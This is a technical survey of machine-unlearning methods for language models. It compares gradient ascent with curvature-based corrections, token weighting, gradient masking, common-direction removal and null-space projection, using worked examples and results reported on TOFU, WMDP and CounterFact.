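| No change | 0.505 |
| Exact correction, (0.01, 1) | 0 |
| Full ascent step, (1, 1) | 49.0 |
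| Best possible ascent step, about (0.02, 0.02) | 0.485 |

The best step along $g_f$ achieves only about 4% of the possible improvement. Any ascent step longer than about (0.04, 0.04) leaves the retain loss higher than it was before the step. No choice of learning rate can fix this, because ascent changes the parameters in the wrong proportions and the learning rate only scales the step.

Because $g_r = -g_f$, a very small ascent step lowers the total retain loss to first order, and all the damage comes from curvature. Language models rarely meet this condition, because developers stop training before the gradients cancel, and the retain set used for unlearning is usually a small sample or a different kind of text. The two gradients can then point the same way, in which case the damage begins with the first step.

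### Adding a retain term

Gradient difference also trains on the retain set, but it does not reach the retrained model either. Suppose a model has one weight $w$, with a retain loss of $\tfrac12 w^2$ and a forget loss of $\tfrac14(w-1)^2$. Training on both losses gives $w = 1/3$, and retraining on the retain loss alone gives $w = 0$. Gradient difference, with the retain loss multiplied by $\lambda = 1$, settles at $w = -1$, which is three times as far from the retrained model as the original was, and on the other side. With $\lambda = 5$ it settles at about −0.11, closer to the retrained model than the original was. With $\lambda = 0.5$ there is no minimum, and $w$ keeps falling.

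In this example, training on the retain loss alone would reach the retrained model, and the ascent term pushes the weight past it. But training on the retain loss alone can be very slow in flat directions. In the two-weight example, with a learning rate of 0.01, the first weight reaches its target in one step, while the second covers only 63% of the distance in 100 steps. Adding the ascent term speeds up forgetting.

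Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derive the difference in outputs between gradient ascent and retraining for linear regression. The difference depends on forget self-leverage and retain cross-leverage, which both involve $H_r^{-1}$. Forget self-leverage is high when the forget examples are unlike the retained ones, and it can then amplify the overshoot. Retain cross-leverage measures how strongly a change directed at the forget examples also affects the retained outputs. NPO and SimNPO reweight the forget examples but generally leave a difference of the same form.

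Another experiment tested unlearning on a small network trained on handwritten digits, with all examples of one digit as the forget set. Four methods brought accuracy on that digit to zero and ended with nearly the same forget loss, between 4.37 and 4.40, but this loss didn't show how closely each method matched retraining. The distance between their outputs on the forget set and those of the retrained model ranged from 0.009 for SimNPO to 0.509 for a method that projects the forget gradient away from the retain gradient.

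SimNPO came close to the retrained model because the weights it gave the forget examples had shrunk to about 0.0001, which practically switched off its forgetting term and left ordinary training on the retain set. The comparison favours a method that does this, because the researchers had made their retrained model by continuing to train the original on the retain set, not by training from scratch. When they swapped the values of $\beta$ used for SimNPO and NPO, the two methods swapped behaviour.

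### Influence functions

The exact correction is closely related to influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if certain examples counted slightly less. If a developer reduces every forget example's contribution to the loss by a small fraction $\epsilon$, the model's optimal weights move by approximately $\epsilon H^{-1} g_f$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the whole training loss. Setting $\epsilon = 1$ estimates the effect of removing the examples entirely.

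This estimate uses $H$ instead of $H_r$, so it includes the curvature from the forget examples. If those examples add a curvature of 1 in the second weight of the earlier example, then $H = \text{diag}(100, 2)$ and the estimate is $(0.01, 0.5)$, which moves the second weight only half as far as it should. The difference matters less when the forget set is a tiny part of the data. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) describes a method by Sekhari and colleagues that avoids this problem by computing the Hessian without the removed data, then adds random noise to the result.

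No one can write down or invert the full Hessian of a large model, so it has to be approximated. *SIMU* (2025) warns that common approximations often produce errors in the estimated weights. One approximation keeps only the Hessian's diagonal, which ignores every interaction between weights.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) describes K-FADE, a method that uses a richer approximation. K-FADE replaces the Hessian with a Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, which describes how the model's outputs respond to changes in its weights, and estimates $G$ in a compact form. It then takes a few uphill steps along $G^{-1}g_f$.

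The direction $G^{-1}g_f$ can also be justified without mentioning retraining. Suppose a developer wants the largest rise in the forget loss for a fixed change in the model's outputs on retained text. McKinney and colleagues measure that change by KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. For a small parameter change $\delta$, the divergence is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\delta$, and the best direction is $G^{-1}g_f$. If $G = \text{diag}(100, 1)$ and $g_f = (1, 1)$, the change $(0.01, 1)$ has a KL divergence of about 0.505 and raises the forget loss by about 1.01. An ascent step with the same divergence, $(0.1, 0.1)$, raises it by only about 0.2.

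McKinney and colleagues report that a single K-FADE step on TOFU improved on the best earlier trade-offs between forget quality and general performance. On WMDP, K-FADE also suppressed hazardous answers while changing retained outputs less than previous methods. Further fine-tuning still weakened the forgetting, but adding the stored update again often restored it. The method is inexact because the researchers add a constant to the diagonal of $G$, which is often nearly impossible to invert without it. The larger that constant is compared with the curvatures, the more the step resembles plain ascent.

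### What fails to carry over to deep networks

The derivation assumed a single bowl-shaped loss, but the loss of a deep network has many valleys, and its curvature changes with the weights. A Hessian measured at the original weights is therefore accurate only near them. In the digit experiment, Zhao and colleagues also tried a one-step correction of the kind that is exact in linear regression. Its outputs on the forgotten digit were further from the retrained model's than those of any other method, at 0.728.

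The formula is also unreliable when a model has memorised the forget set. The model's loss on those examples is then close to zero, and so is $g_f$. The curvature may also be nearly zero in many directions that the retained examples don't constrain. In those directions, the correction is a tiny gradient divided by a tiny curvature, so a small error in either can change the result greatly.

Retraining can also produce different models from the same data, because the final weights depend on the starting weights and the order of the examples. A fair comparison therefore has to cover the range of these models. The quadratic example doesn't show this problem because every run ends at the same minimum.

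The formula $H_r^{-1}g_f$ predicts the effect of deleting particular training examples, and $g_f$ has to be the gradient of those examples. When a developer wants to remove knowledge of dangerous viruses, no one can list those examples, so the forget set only represents the subject and the formula loses its original meaning. McKinney and colleagues therefore treat removing a concept as a separate problem, where they aim only to make certain outputs less likely while changing the rest as little as possible. Curvature helps with this aim, but it doesn't show what a model without the concept would look like.

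There is also little evidence yet that curvature can predict which knowledge unlearning will damage in a language model. On TOFU, Zhao and colleagues computed leverage scores for a Llama model with 1 billion weights before unlearning. The scores correlated with how much the model later changed on each retained example, but only at 0.26 to 0.49, and much simpler scores based on loss or gradient size did about as well. The researchers had to approximate the curvature heavily and stopped unlearning early, so the theory may be better than this test suggests.

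### When the forget set resembles the retain set

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) attributes many of ascent's failures to statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets, which means that examples in one carry information about examples in the other. A retrained model can then do well on forget examples it has never seen by generalising from the retained ones, but ascent pushes performance on those forget examples down.

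The clearest case is a forget set chosen at random from the training data. To the retrained model, these examples are simply new examples of a familiar kind, so it should do about as well on them as on any other test. If the forget set has $n$ examples, the probability that the retrained model's accuracy on it differs from its test accuracy by at least $\epsilon$ is no more than

$$2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

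With 1,000 forget examples, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. If the retrained model scores 90% on the test, an unlearned model that scores 40% on the forget set has almost certainly lost more than retraining would have removed. This matters less for randomly assigned phone numbers, because a retrained model would fail on unseen numbers too. For a subject such as biology, a retrained model may be able to infer much of the forget set from the remaining data.

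Mavrothalassitis and colleagues then analysed a version of logistic regression with an exponential loss, where they could solve for the final weights. Suppose 90 retained examples and 10 forget examples all teach the same thing, and a small penalty discourages large weights. Retraining without the 10 forget examples gives the same weight as the original model, about 1.75 for a penalty strength of 0.1. Gradient difference instead minimises the average retain loss minus the average forget loss. These averages are equal at every weight, so they cancel, and the penalty pulls the weight to zero, erasing everything the model has learned.

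The update can even move a weight in the opposite direction from retraining. Suppose a weight depends on 40 of 80 retained examples and 8 of 20 forget examples. Retraining would raise the weight slightly, from 1.30 to 1.33, because the examples it depends on would make up a larger share of the data. Gradient difference lowers it to 0.57. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that the two solutions lie on opposite sides of the original weight for a range of forget-set sizes. Stopping early does not help in those cases because the first step already moves away from the retrained model.

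Later training on the retain set may not repair the damage. The researchers show this with a two-weight classifier and 14 training points, four of which sit at the same position. Two of those four are to be forgotten. Retraining without them barely changes the model, which classifies 11 of the 12 remaining points correctly. In gradient difference, the two points to forget cancel the two to keep at that position. The best solution for the altered loss therefore gets the other ten points right and both of those kept points wrong. This solution lies in a separate valley from the retrained model, so ordinary training on the retain set cannot leave it. A different balance between the forget and retain terms would prevent the failure in this example, but the researchers note that a similar failure can be constructed for any fixed balance.

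Their experiments used image classifiers, mainly a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of images in 10 classes. They compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models and 100 retrained ones to account for variation between training runs. With gradient ascent or gradient difference, most settings either left the model almost unchanged or broke it. The hardest forget sets contained the examples with the greatest shared influence on the model's predictions, and no setting made progress on one of these sets.

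When the forget set had only ten random images, gradient ascent sometimes came close to the retrained models, but only with the right learning rate and stopping point. A developer would need to compare against the retrained models to know when to stop. On another forget set, with 0.2% of the data, some gradient-difference runs succeeded with about a quarter of the compute needed for full retraining.

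The theory covers very simple models, and the experiments do not include language models. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of statistical dependence, because more influential forget sets differ from random ones in other ways. But in the 90-and-10 example, gradient ascent fails even without a complicated network. Dependence in the data can make ascent go wrong even when someone knows exactly which weight stores the knowledge.

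### Why ascent collapses and what weighting changes

In the logistic example, the penalty on large weights limits how far the model moves, but plain ascent on a language model has no such penalty. The loss has no upper limit, because a token's probability can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loss is 13.8 at a probability of one in a million and 27.6 at one in a trillion. The retrained model has an ordinary loss, but the ascent objective counts every increase beyond it just as much. Zhang and colleagues saw this on TOFU, where forget quality improved briefly and then fell as the model moved past the retrained one.

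NPO limits this reward by giving less weight to answers that have already become unlikely, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the weight falls. When an answer's probability has fallen to a tenth of the original, the weight is 0.18 with $\beta = 1$ but 0.89 with $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes plain ascent. The weighting slows the movement and changes how much each forget example counts, but each example still contributes its ascent gradient, with no correction for curvature.

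In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang and colleagues tracked these effects while a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model forgot 5% of the TOFU authors. At each step, they took the dot product of the objective's gradient with the gradients of the forget and retain losses. Under plain ascent, both products became very negative, meaning that ascent damaged retained knowledge on a similar scale to the knowledge being removed. The effects were largest in the early layers. Every objective they examined harmed retained knowledge to some degree unless they added a retain term.

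Gradient ascent pushes a token's score down with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This push doesn't fade as the token becomes less likely, but it never exceeds 1. The runaway damage has been attributed to the factor $1/p$ in the gradient of $\log p$, which grows as $p$ falls. But the slope of $p$ with respect to the score is $p(1-p)$, so that factor cancels.

NPO's weighting is also flawed because it treats a whole answer as one unit. If each token in a 50-token answer loses a tenth of its probability, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.5% of its original value. With $\beta = 1$, the weight drops to 0.01, although the model has barely forgotten any single token. Wang and colleagues found that NPO tends to give larger weights to examples whose unlearning does little harm to retained knowledge, but it gave sizeable weights to some that do harm it and very small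 weights to some useful ones. They therefore tried weighting each token separately, in a variant called TNPO, and proposed the weighted ascent (WGA) that Wybitul and colleagues later used.

The table shows their results for gradient ascent on Llama 2, with an added term that keeps outputs on the retained data close to the original model's. The columns give general performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three sizes of forget set. Forget quality is the logarithm of a p-value, so a model that scored zero would be indistinguishable from a retrained one.

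| Method | General performance, 1% | General performance, 5% | General performance, 10% | Forget quality, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −32.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −12.4 |
| NPO | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | −10.0 |
| TNPO | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 | −32.1 |
| WGA | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 | −16.3 |

Gradient ascent collapsed on the two larger forget sets despite the retain term. Token weighting prevented this but did not bring the model close to the retrained one. TNPO preserved general performance and made the forgotten answers very hard to extract, but by the forget-quality test it was as far from the retrained model as the original model had been. Wang and colleagues consider their token-weighted methods more practical than NPO because the methods preserve retained knowledge better. They acknowledge that the two measures of forgetting give conflicting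 results and leave open whether complete removal or a match with the retrained model is the better goal.

Wang and colleagues' dot products share a limitation with gradient ascent. To use them as a measure of performance, the researchers assume that a matrix describing the effect of curvature scales all directions about equally. In the two-weight example, that assumption would hide the entire difference between ascent and the exact correction.

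### Memorising first and then going the other way

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, propose a way to forget without ascent. They first train the original model further on the forget set, so that it memorises those examples even more strongly, while a KL term keeps its answers on the retain set close to the original ones. They then extrapolate in the opposite direction:

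$$\theta_{\text{forget}} = \theta^* + \alpha(\theta^* - \theta_{\text{memorised}})$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how far to extrapolate. If memorising changed a weight from 2.0 to 2.1, extrapolating with $\alpha = 4$ would move it from 2.0 to 1.6. The training only lowers a loss, so it cannot diverge as gradient ascent can.

For a single small step, memorising and then reversing the weight change is equivalent to gradient ascent. Memorising moves the weights by $-\eta g_f$, and reversing that movement gives $+\alpha\eta g_f$. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) uses the same equivalence when it replaces forgetting a data point with learning one whose gradient is opposite. Any advantage over gradient ascent must come from the displacement accumulated over many steps.

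That displacement can contain information about curvature that a single gradient lacks. In the two-weight example, suppose the slope of the forget loss stays at $(1, 1)$ and the KL term has curvatures of 100 and 1. Memorising then moves the weights towards $(-0.01, -1)$, where the two terms balance. Reversing this with $\alpha = 1$ gives $(0.01, 1)$, the exact correction. The KL term has divided the movement by the curvature, so there is no need to compute a Hessian. But after one step with a learning rate of 0.01, the reversed displacement is only $(0.01, 0.01)$, and after 100 steps it is $(0.01, 0.63)$. The benefit therefore depends on training long enough for the weights to get close to the balance point in the flat directions.

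Without a retain term, nothing in the procedure protects the knowledge that the model should keep. Wu and colleagues tested a version without one, which subtracts the weight change from fine-tuning on the forget set, and found it barely selective. Even with a retain term, the method relies on the model responding to a large reversed weight change as it would to a small one. Fine-tuning on the forget set may also strengthen an answer through different weights from the ones that would differ in a retrained model, particularly if the original model already predicts the forget set almost perfectly.

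Huang and colleagues' results on TOFU are modest. Their best version reached a forget quality of 0.068 on Llama 2, where retraining scores 1 and the usual pass mark is 0.05. Three existing methods reached 0.054, and plain ascent reached 0.014. Forget quality improved as $\alpha$ increased from 0.5 to 4 but fell at 8, which suggests that the assumption of a linear response no longer held. On the retain set, the model's answers had an overlap of 0.98 with the reference answers, compared with 0.90 after ascent.

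The comparison provides little evidence about collapse, because plain ascent did not collapse in the paper's table: its general performance was 0.633, compared with 0.635 for the original model. The method avoids ascent's unbounded objective, and with a retain term it may find a better direction. But it still uses a displacement measured on the other side of the original model in place of the unknown difference between the original and retrained models.

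### How much should retained behaviour change?

Most unlearning methods treat any change in retained behaviour as damage, but retraining changes it too. In the two-weight example, the exact correction lowers the retain loss by 0.505. If the KL term has the same curvatures as the retain loss, the same correction raises the KL term by 0.505. A method that held retained outputs exactly fixed would prevent the weights from reaching the retrained model. Zhao and colleagues show the same effect in linear regression, where removing the forget set generally changes the outputs on every input that shares some leverage with it.

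On TOFU, these changes are very small. In Huang and colleagues' table, retraining lowers Llama 2's general performance from 0.635 to 0.627 and leaves the overlap on retained answers at 0.98. For Phi-1.5, a smaller model, general performance rises slightly. Losses as large as those from ascent or NPO in Wang and colleagues' experiment are therefore damage from the unlearning method, not a natural result of removing the authors.

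Facts about a few invented authors are an easy case, because hardly anything else depends on them. But a model trained without any biology would probably know less medicine too. Some of the loss in related subjects after unlearning might therefore also occur with retraining, which makes the original model a poor standard for judging that loss. For a concept with no defined set of training examples, no one can say exactly how much loss to expect from retraining.

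Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, study a related mistake in models that developers keep fine-tuning after unlearning. Some defences against relearning simulate a later round of fine-tuning. If a defence requires the updated model to match its earlier outputs on retained text, it penalises legitimate learning as well as damage. Their method, Update-Matched Unlearning, applies the same simulated update to a reference copy without the defence, then compares the two updated models. It does not penalise changes that both models share.

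In a test on a 3-billion-weight Llama model, the gradient from the fixed reference consistently opposed the gradient for learning a new task. Weakening the retain term would only have made each harmful step smaller. The conflict almost disappeared with the matched reference. Across the experiments, the method reduced relearning by roughly 30 percentage points when an attacker trained on part of the forget set, and it raised accuracy on new tasks by 3.5 points on average.

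These results concern later fine-tuning and don't test how closely a model matches a retrained one. The same reasoning applies, though, because a retain term tied to the original model also discourages changes that retraining would have made. Replacing the original model as the reference would require estimating how the retrained model would behave on retained text, which for a large language model is almost as hard as retraining.

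## Unlearning Paris without unlearning Rome

Correcting for curvature takes a lot of compute. Deleting the parts of the ordinary gradient that would damage other knowledge also improves the direction of an unlearning step, and takes less compute. There can be a lot to delete. Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025), in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, found that unlearning the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearned the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly.

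Sondej and Yang repeated the test on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. The updates for Paris and Madrid had a cosine similarity of 0.84. Cosine similarity is the dot product of the two updates divided by the product of their lengths. If both gradients have the same length, then by the first-order rule, a small step that raises the loss on Paris raises the loss on Madrid by 84% as much. This figure describes a single step, so it doesn't show how many capitals a model would get wrong after a full unlearning run.

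### What the two capitals share

Sondej and Yang compared the Paris update with the updates for many other sentences.

| Sentence | Similarity to the Paris update |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
| The capital of France is Paris, in German | 54% |
| The same, in Spanish | 48% |
| The same, in Russian | 16% |
| The same, in Portuguese | 4% |
| Salt contains sodium | 10% |
| The library is quiet | −1% |

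The update is far more similar to the update for a different fact in English than to the update for the same fact in Portuguese. So a developer who used it would damage the model's knowledge of Madrid and still have to unlearn Paris again in other languages.

The progress report suggests that the model is mostly forgetting what the English word "capital" means in this context. The false statement that Paris is the capital of Italy was unaffected, so the update probably does more than suppress the word "Paris" everywhere. The report also found little transfer to languages with other alphabets, but the Portuguese result shows the alphabet can't fully explain this. Sondej and Yang point instead to similar words, such as the German "ist" and the Spanish "es".

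The overlap arises from the way training computes an update. For one token, the gradient for a weight matrix is the incoming activation $a$ multiplied by the gradient $d$ that flows back to the matrix's output. The similarity of two such updates is therefore a product:

$$\cos(\text{update}_1, \text{update}_2) = \cos(a_1, a_2)\,\cos(d_1, d_2)$$

If the activations have a similarity of 0.95 and the gradients 0.88, the updates have a similarity of 0.95 × 0.88, or about 0.84. Neither factor can exceed 1, so the updates can be this similar only if the activations and the gradients each have a similarity of at least 0.84. Sondej and Yang found that activations were very similar across different facts, and gradients somewhat less so.

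### Keeping only the weights that agree

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, remove part of the overlap with a method they call Disruption Masking. Let $g_u$ be the gradient of the unlearning loss, which the developer minimises. For plain gradient ascent, $g_u = -g_f$. One step works as follows:

1. Compute the retain gradient $g_r$.
2. Compute $g_u$ on forget examples.
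3. For each weight, compare the signs of the two gradients. Keep the entry of $g_u$ if they agree, and set it to zero if they differ.
4. Subtract $\eta$ times the remaining gradient from the weights.

By the first-order rule, the retain loss changes by

$$\Delta L_r \approx -\eta \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{kept}} g_{u,i}\, g_{r,i}$$

Every kept pair has matching signs, so every product in the sum is positive and, to first order, the retain loss cannot rise. The unlearning loss falls by $\eta$ times the sum of the squares of the kept entries. The proof holds for any $g_u$, so a developer can use the mask with any unlearning objective.

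Suppose the unlearning loss has gradient $g_u = (3, -2, 1)$ and the retain loss has gradient $g_r = (1, 4, 0.5)$. Their dot product is $3 - 8 + 0.5 = -4.5$, so to first order, an unmasked step with learning rate $\eta$ raises the retain loss by $4.5\eta$. The gradients have opposite signs only at the second weight. Masking that weight changes the unlearning gradient to $(3, 0, 1)$, and the retain loss then falls by $3.5\eta$. The unlearning loss falls by $10\eta$ instead of $14\eta$, so the masked step keeps about 71% of the first-order forgetting.

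A-GEM, a method from research on models that learn several tasks in turn, instead projects the unlearning gradient so that it is perpendicular to $g_r$. The progress report found that projection helped less than masking, although projection looks better in this example, where it keeps 92% of the forgetting and leaves the retain loss unchanged. One possible reason is that projection allows harm through one weight as long as gains through other weights offset it, and those gains may not offset the harm on different text. The last column of the table shows this for a text with the retain gradient $(0.5, 4, 0.2)$, which neither method used.

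| Step | Forgetting kept | Change in retain loss | Change on the other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked, (3, −2, 1) | 100% | +4.5η | +6.3η |
| Masked, (3, 0, 1) | 71% | −3.5η | −1.7η |
| Projected, (3.26, −0.96, 1.13) | 92% | 0 | +2.0η |

The masked step is safe on the other text because the signs are the same there, even though the sizes differ. If the first entry had been −1 instead of 0.5, the masked step would have raised the loss too.

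A single batch of retain text gives a noisy estimate of these signs, so Sondej and colleagues use a running average of retain gradients from many batches. They found no benefit from averaging the unlearning gradient in the same way, which suggests that it matters more to estimate accurately what a step would damage than what it would remove.

### How masking compares with other methods

The full method, MUDMAN, adds two components to the mask. It rescales the unlearning gradient to a constant length, because otherwise the gradient shrinks late in the run and forgetting slows. It also uses meta-learning, computing the unlearning gradient on a copy of the model that keeps training on the forget set. Sondej and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning soon makes the unwanted circuits inactive, so gradients no longer reach them, and that training the copy reactivates them.

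The researchers tested MUDMAN on three models with between 14 million and about 1 billion weights. One task was to forget how to write Python while keeping performance on Wikipedia text, and another used texts about molecular biology. An automated search ran hundreds of trials for each method. Every trial ended with a fixed amount of retraining on the forget set, so the scores measure what stayed forgotten. For the loss-based tests, they rejected any trial that raised the retain loss by more than 0.05.

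MUDMAN beat TAR, an earlier method based on meta-learning, in every setup, with a reported improvement of 40%. Most of this advantage came from the mask, and removing it hurt performance the most. Removing either of the other components sometimes made no difference. The comparison with TAR is not quite fair, however, because it left out TAR's initial step, which adds noise to the model's representations.

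The results on hazardous biology were weaker. Without unlearning, the model answered 43.5% of the WMDP biology questions correctly after the same retraining. MUDMAN lowered this score more than TAR did, but a co-author called the drop underwhelming in the discussion below the progress report. He blamed the method's remaining lack of selectivity and the small overlap between the training texts and the questions.

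### Removing the common directions first

To see where masking fails, Sondej and Yang then unlearned Paris, using Rome as the retain example for choosing the mask, and measured the damage to Madrid. The weights that mattered for Rome did not exactly match those that mattered for Madrid, so the mask did not prevent all the damage. For comparison, they measured how well the forgetting carried over to a rewording, "France's capital is Paris". With a mask on individual weights, the damage to Madrid was 33% of this intended effect.

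The damaging weights formed stripes along the rows and columns of the matrix, as one would expect if each update is an activation multiplied by a gradient. Masking whole rows and columns reduced the figure to 5%. But an entry of an activation can take part in many features because of superposition, so deleting it may remove something relevant to the fact as well. Sondej and Yang therefore remove directions instead, in a method they call Collapse of Irrelevant Representations, or CIR:

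1. Run the forget texts through the model, and record the activations entering each MLP matrix and the gradients arriving at its output.
2. Compute the mean of each collection and its principal components, the directions along which the values vary most.
3. Remove the mean and 24 principal components from each activation, and the mean and 36 components from each gradient.
4. Multiply the remaining activations and gradients to get the update. Recompute the common directions after each pass over the data.

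The method assumes a direction that appears in many texts is irrelevant to any one fact. It needs no retain examples to find these directions, although Sondej and Yang usually add some retain training.

Suppose the activation for France is $(4, 1, 0, 0)$, for Spain $(4, 0, 1, 0)$ and for Italy $(4, 0, 0, 1)$, where the first number represents what the three sentences share. An ordinary update for France changes the layer's output on each sentence in proportion to the dot product of that sentence's activation with France's. This is 17 for France and 16 for the other two, so the damage to Spain and Italy is 94% as large as the intended effect. Removing the shared direction from the activation used for the update leaves $(0, 1, 0, 0)$, whose dot product is 1 with France and 0 with Spain and Italy. The update then leaves the output for Spain and Italy unchanged, but it has only a seventeenth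 of its original effect on France, so the developer has to take larger steps or more of them.

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions selected from WMDP, training on three simple sentences per question. They stopped unlearning when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. At that limit, neither gradient difference nor Circuit Breakers, which pushes activations on forget text away from their original values, lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Sondej and Yang therefore allowed these two methods a 3% rise in loss. They then retrained every model on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%.

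After this attack, CIR had lowered accuracy on biology 80 times as much as the better of the two other methods, and accuracy on cybersecurity 30 times as much. These ratios are so large because the other methods had lowered accuracy very little. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the 80-fold ratio means that the better of them had lowered biology accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

A smaller experiment on the cybersecurity questions shows the effect of removing the common directions more clearly. Without any retain training, accuracy after the attack was 57.2% with the Circuit Breakers loss alone, 43.7% when the researchers also removed the common directions, and 37.4% when they then replaced that loss with one that targets the MLP outputs directly. All three figures come from the layers where CIR worked best.

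Damage to general performance also predicted how much forgotten knowledge the relearning attack would recover. Across 50 runs, forgetting that occurred before the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1% usually survived the attack, while later forgetting was usually reversible. This fits Sondej and Yang's idea that relearning works by repairing shared concepts. Part of the pattern could arise because accuracy stops falling once it reaches chance, although they note that the probability of producing the harmful answer kept falling.

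### Protecting chosen activations exactly

CIR decides what to leave alone by looking for whatever is common. AlphaEdit, the editing method that changed the storage weights in LACUNA no more precisely than chance, uses a sample of facts to keep. Fang and colleagues run 100,000 facts from Wikipedia through the model and store the activations entering a weight matrix $W$ as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. They then find the directions that these activations hardly use, meaning those for which the matrix $K_0K_0^\top$ has an eigenvalue below 0.01. A projection $P$ restricts the change $\Delta$ to these directions, so that

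$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0$$

If the eigenvalues were exactly zero, the two sides would be equal. The layer would then give the same output on every protected fact, however large the change to its weights, because its output is linear in them. Disruption Masking does not guarantee this for large steps.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Niccolò Ronchetti, applies this kind of projection to unlearning. Its protected sample is the harmless half of 2,076 question pairs from ConceptGuard. Ronchetti keeps enough of the main directions, the columns of a matrix $V$, to account for 95% of the activations' squared length. He then multiplies each update by

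$$P = I - VV^\top$$

$P$ maps any activation that lies entirely along the protected directions to zero, so the layer's output for that activation doesn't change. The remaining 5% is unprotected. Ronchetti applies the projection to the output matrices of the attention layers in the last quarter of the network, where the protected directions take up only 8% of the dimensions on average.

He uses the projection in two methods. The first trains a LoRA adapter by gradient ascent on passages about cyberattacks, with a cap on the loss's contribution. The second, which needs no training, computes the main directions of activations on harmful text and subtracts their contribution from the weights, apart from the protected part. The adapter gave better results on open-ended questions, and the table shows its effect on four small open models.

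| Model | Harmful requests answered | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

All four models continued to answer at least 99.8% of the harmless questions. Unlearning mostly made Qwen refuse more often, which looks like the separation a developer would want, but its WMDP score shows that it retained nearly all its knowledge of cyberattacks. SmolLM3, which hardly ever refused before unlearning, did not refuse more afterwards. Ronchetti also concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusals they could already give.

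The score for harmless questions can also miss damage, because it measures whether the model answers, not whether the answer is right. Granite lost 20 points on MMLU and still got an almost perfect score.

It is also unclear how much the projection contributed. Ronchetti trained a second adapter on Qwen without it, and his results show no loss of harmless answers for that adapter either. When asked directly, the unprojected версion answered 4.2% of harmful requests and the projected version answered 1.5%. But when a harmless question and answer came first, the unprojected version answered none, while the projected version answered 15.8%. Ronchetti attributes this to damage in how the unprojected model processes the harmless example. He did not compare his method with RMU or NPO.

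In a relearning test, the model with the projected adapter did not regain half of its lost WMDP accuracy within 100 training steps, while the version without projection did so after 30. However, accuracy had dropped by only 1.2 points, so half of the drop is about 12 of the 1,987 questions.

### Where the guarantees stop

Disruption Masking protects the retain loss only for steps small enough that curvature doesn't matter. Suppose the retain loss in the earlier example has a curvature of 100 in each weight. The masked step then changes the loss by about $-3.5\eta + 500\eta^2$. With $\eta = 0.001$ the loss falls by 0.003, but with $\eta = 0.01$ it rises by 0.015. In practice, Sondej and colleagues also train on retain text at every step and discard runs that do too much damage. They also tried computing the unlearning gradient once, on the original model, and reusing it. This worked about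 as well as the full method at first, but the gradient became outdated later in the run.

Even for a tiny step, the mask protects only the average loss over the retain examples. If the slope of the loss with respect to one weight is 5 for one example and −3 for another, the average is 1, and the mask allows a positive entry of the unlearning gradient. If that entry is 3, the loss on the first example falls by $15\eta$ and the loss on the second rises by $9\eta$. Sondej and colleagues tried a more cautious version that adds up the absolute values of the retain gradients, so that opposite effects can't cancel. It performed worse than the simple mask.

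An exact projection removes the limit on step size, but its protection still depends on which facts are in the sample. In the example with three capitals, suppose a developer protects only the activation for Spain. The part of the French activation perpendicular to it is about $(0.24, 1, -0.94, 0)$. An update along this direction leaves Spain untouched but affects Italy about 48% as strongly as France. If the developer instead protected ten capitals with the same pattern, still not including Italy, the relative effect on Italy would fall to 9%. The protection extends to similar facts outside the sample, but it takes many examples to cover what they all share.

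AlphaEdit's results show the same limit in real models. CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false edits, checks whether each edit changes answers about closely related subjects with the same relation, as with Paris and Rome. Even with 100,000 protected facts, the score for leaving these neighbours unchanged fell from 89.5% to 67.9% after 2,000 edits to Llama 3, according to Fang and colleagues. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) got 69.0% in a reproducibility study. The projection still helps, since MEMIT, which only penalises changes to the sampled facts, scored 51.6%.

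Suresh and Hariharan also made more than the 3,000 edits used in the original tests. By 5,000, all four models they tested gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one only about half the time. They suggest that the edits may have used up the unprotected directions. But by 10,000 edits GPT-J had recovered almost completely and Llama 3 partly, which this explanation doesn't predict. The researchers also could not rule out an evaluation error. The method failed on Gemma 2 as well, possibly because that model rescales the output of each MLP.

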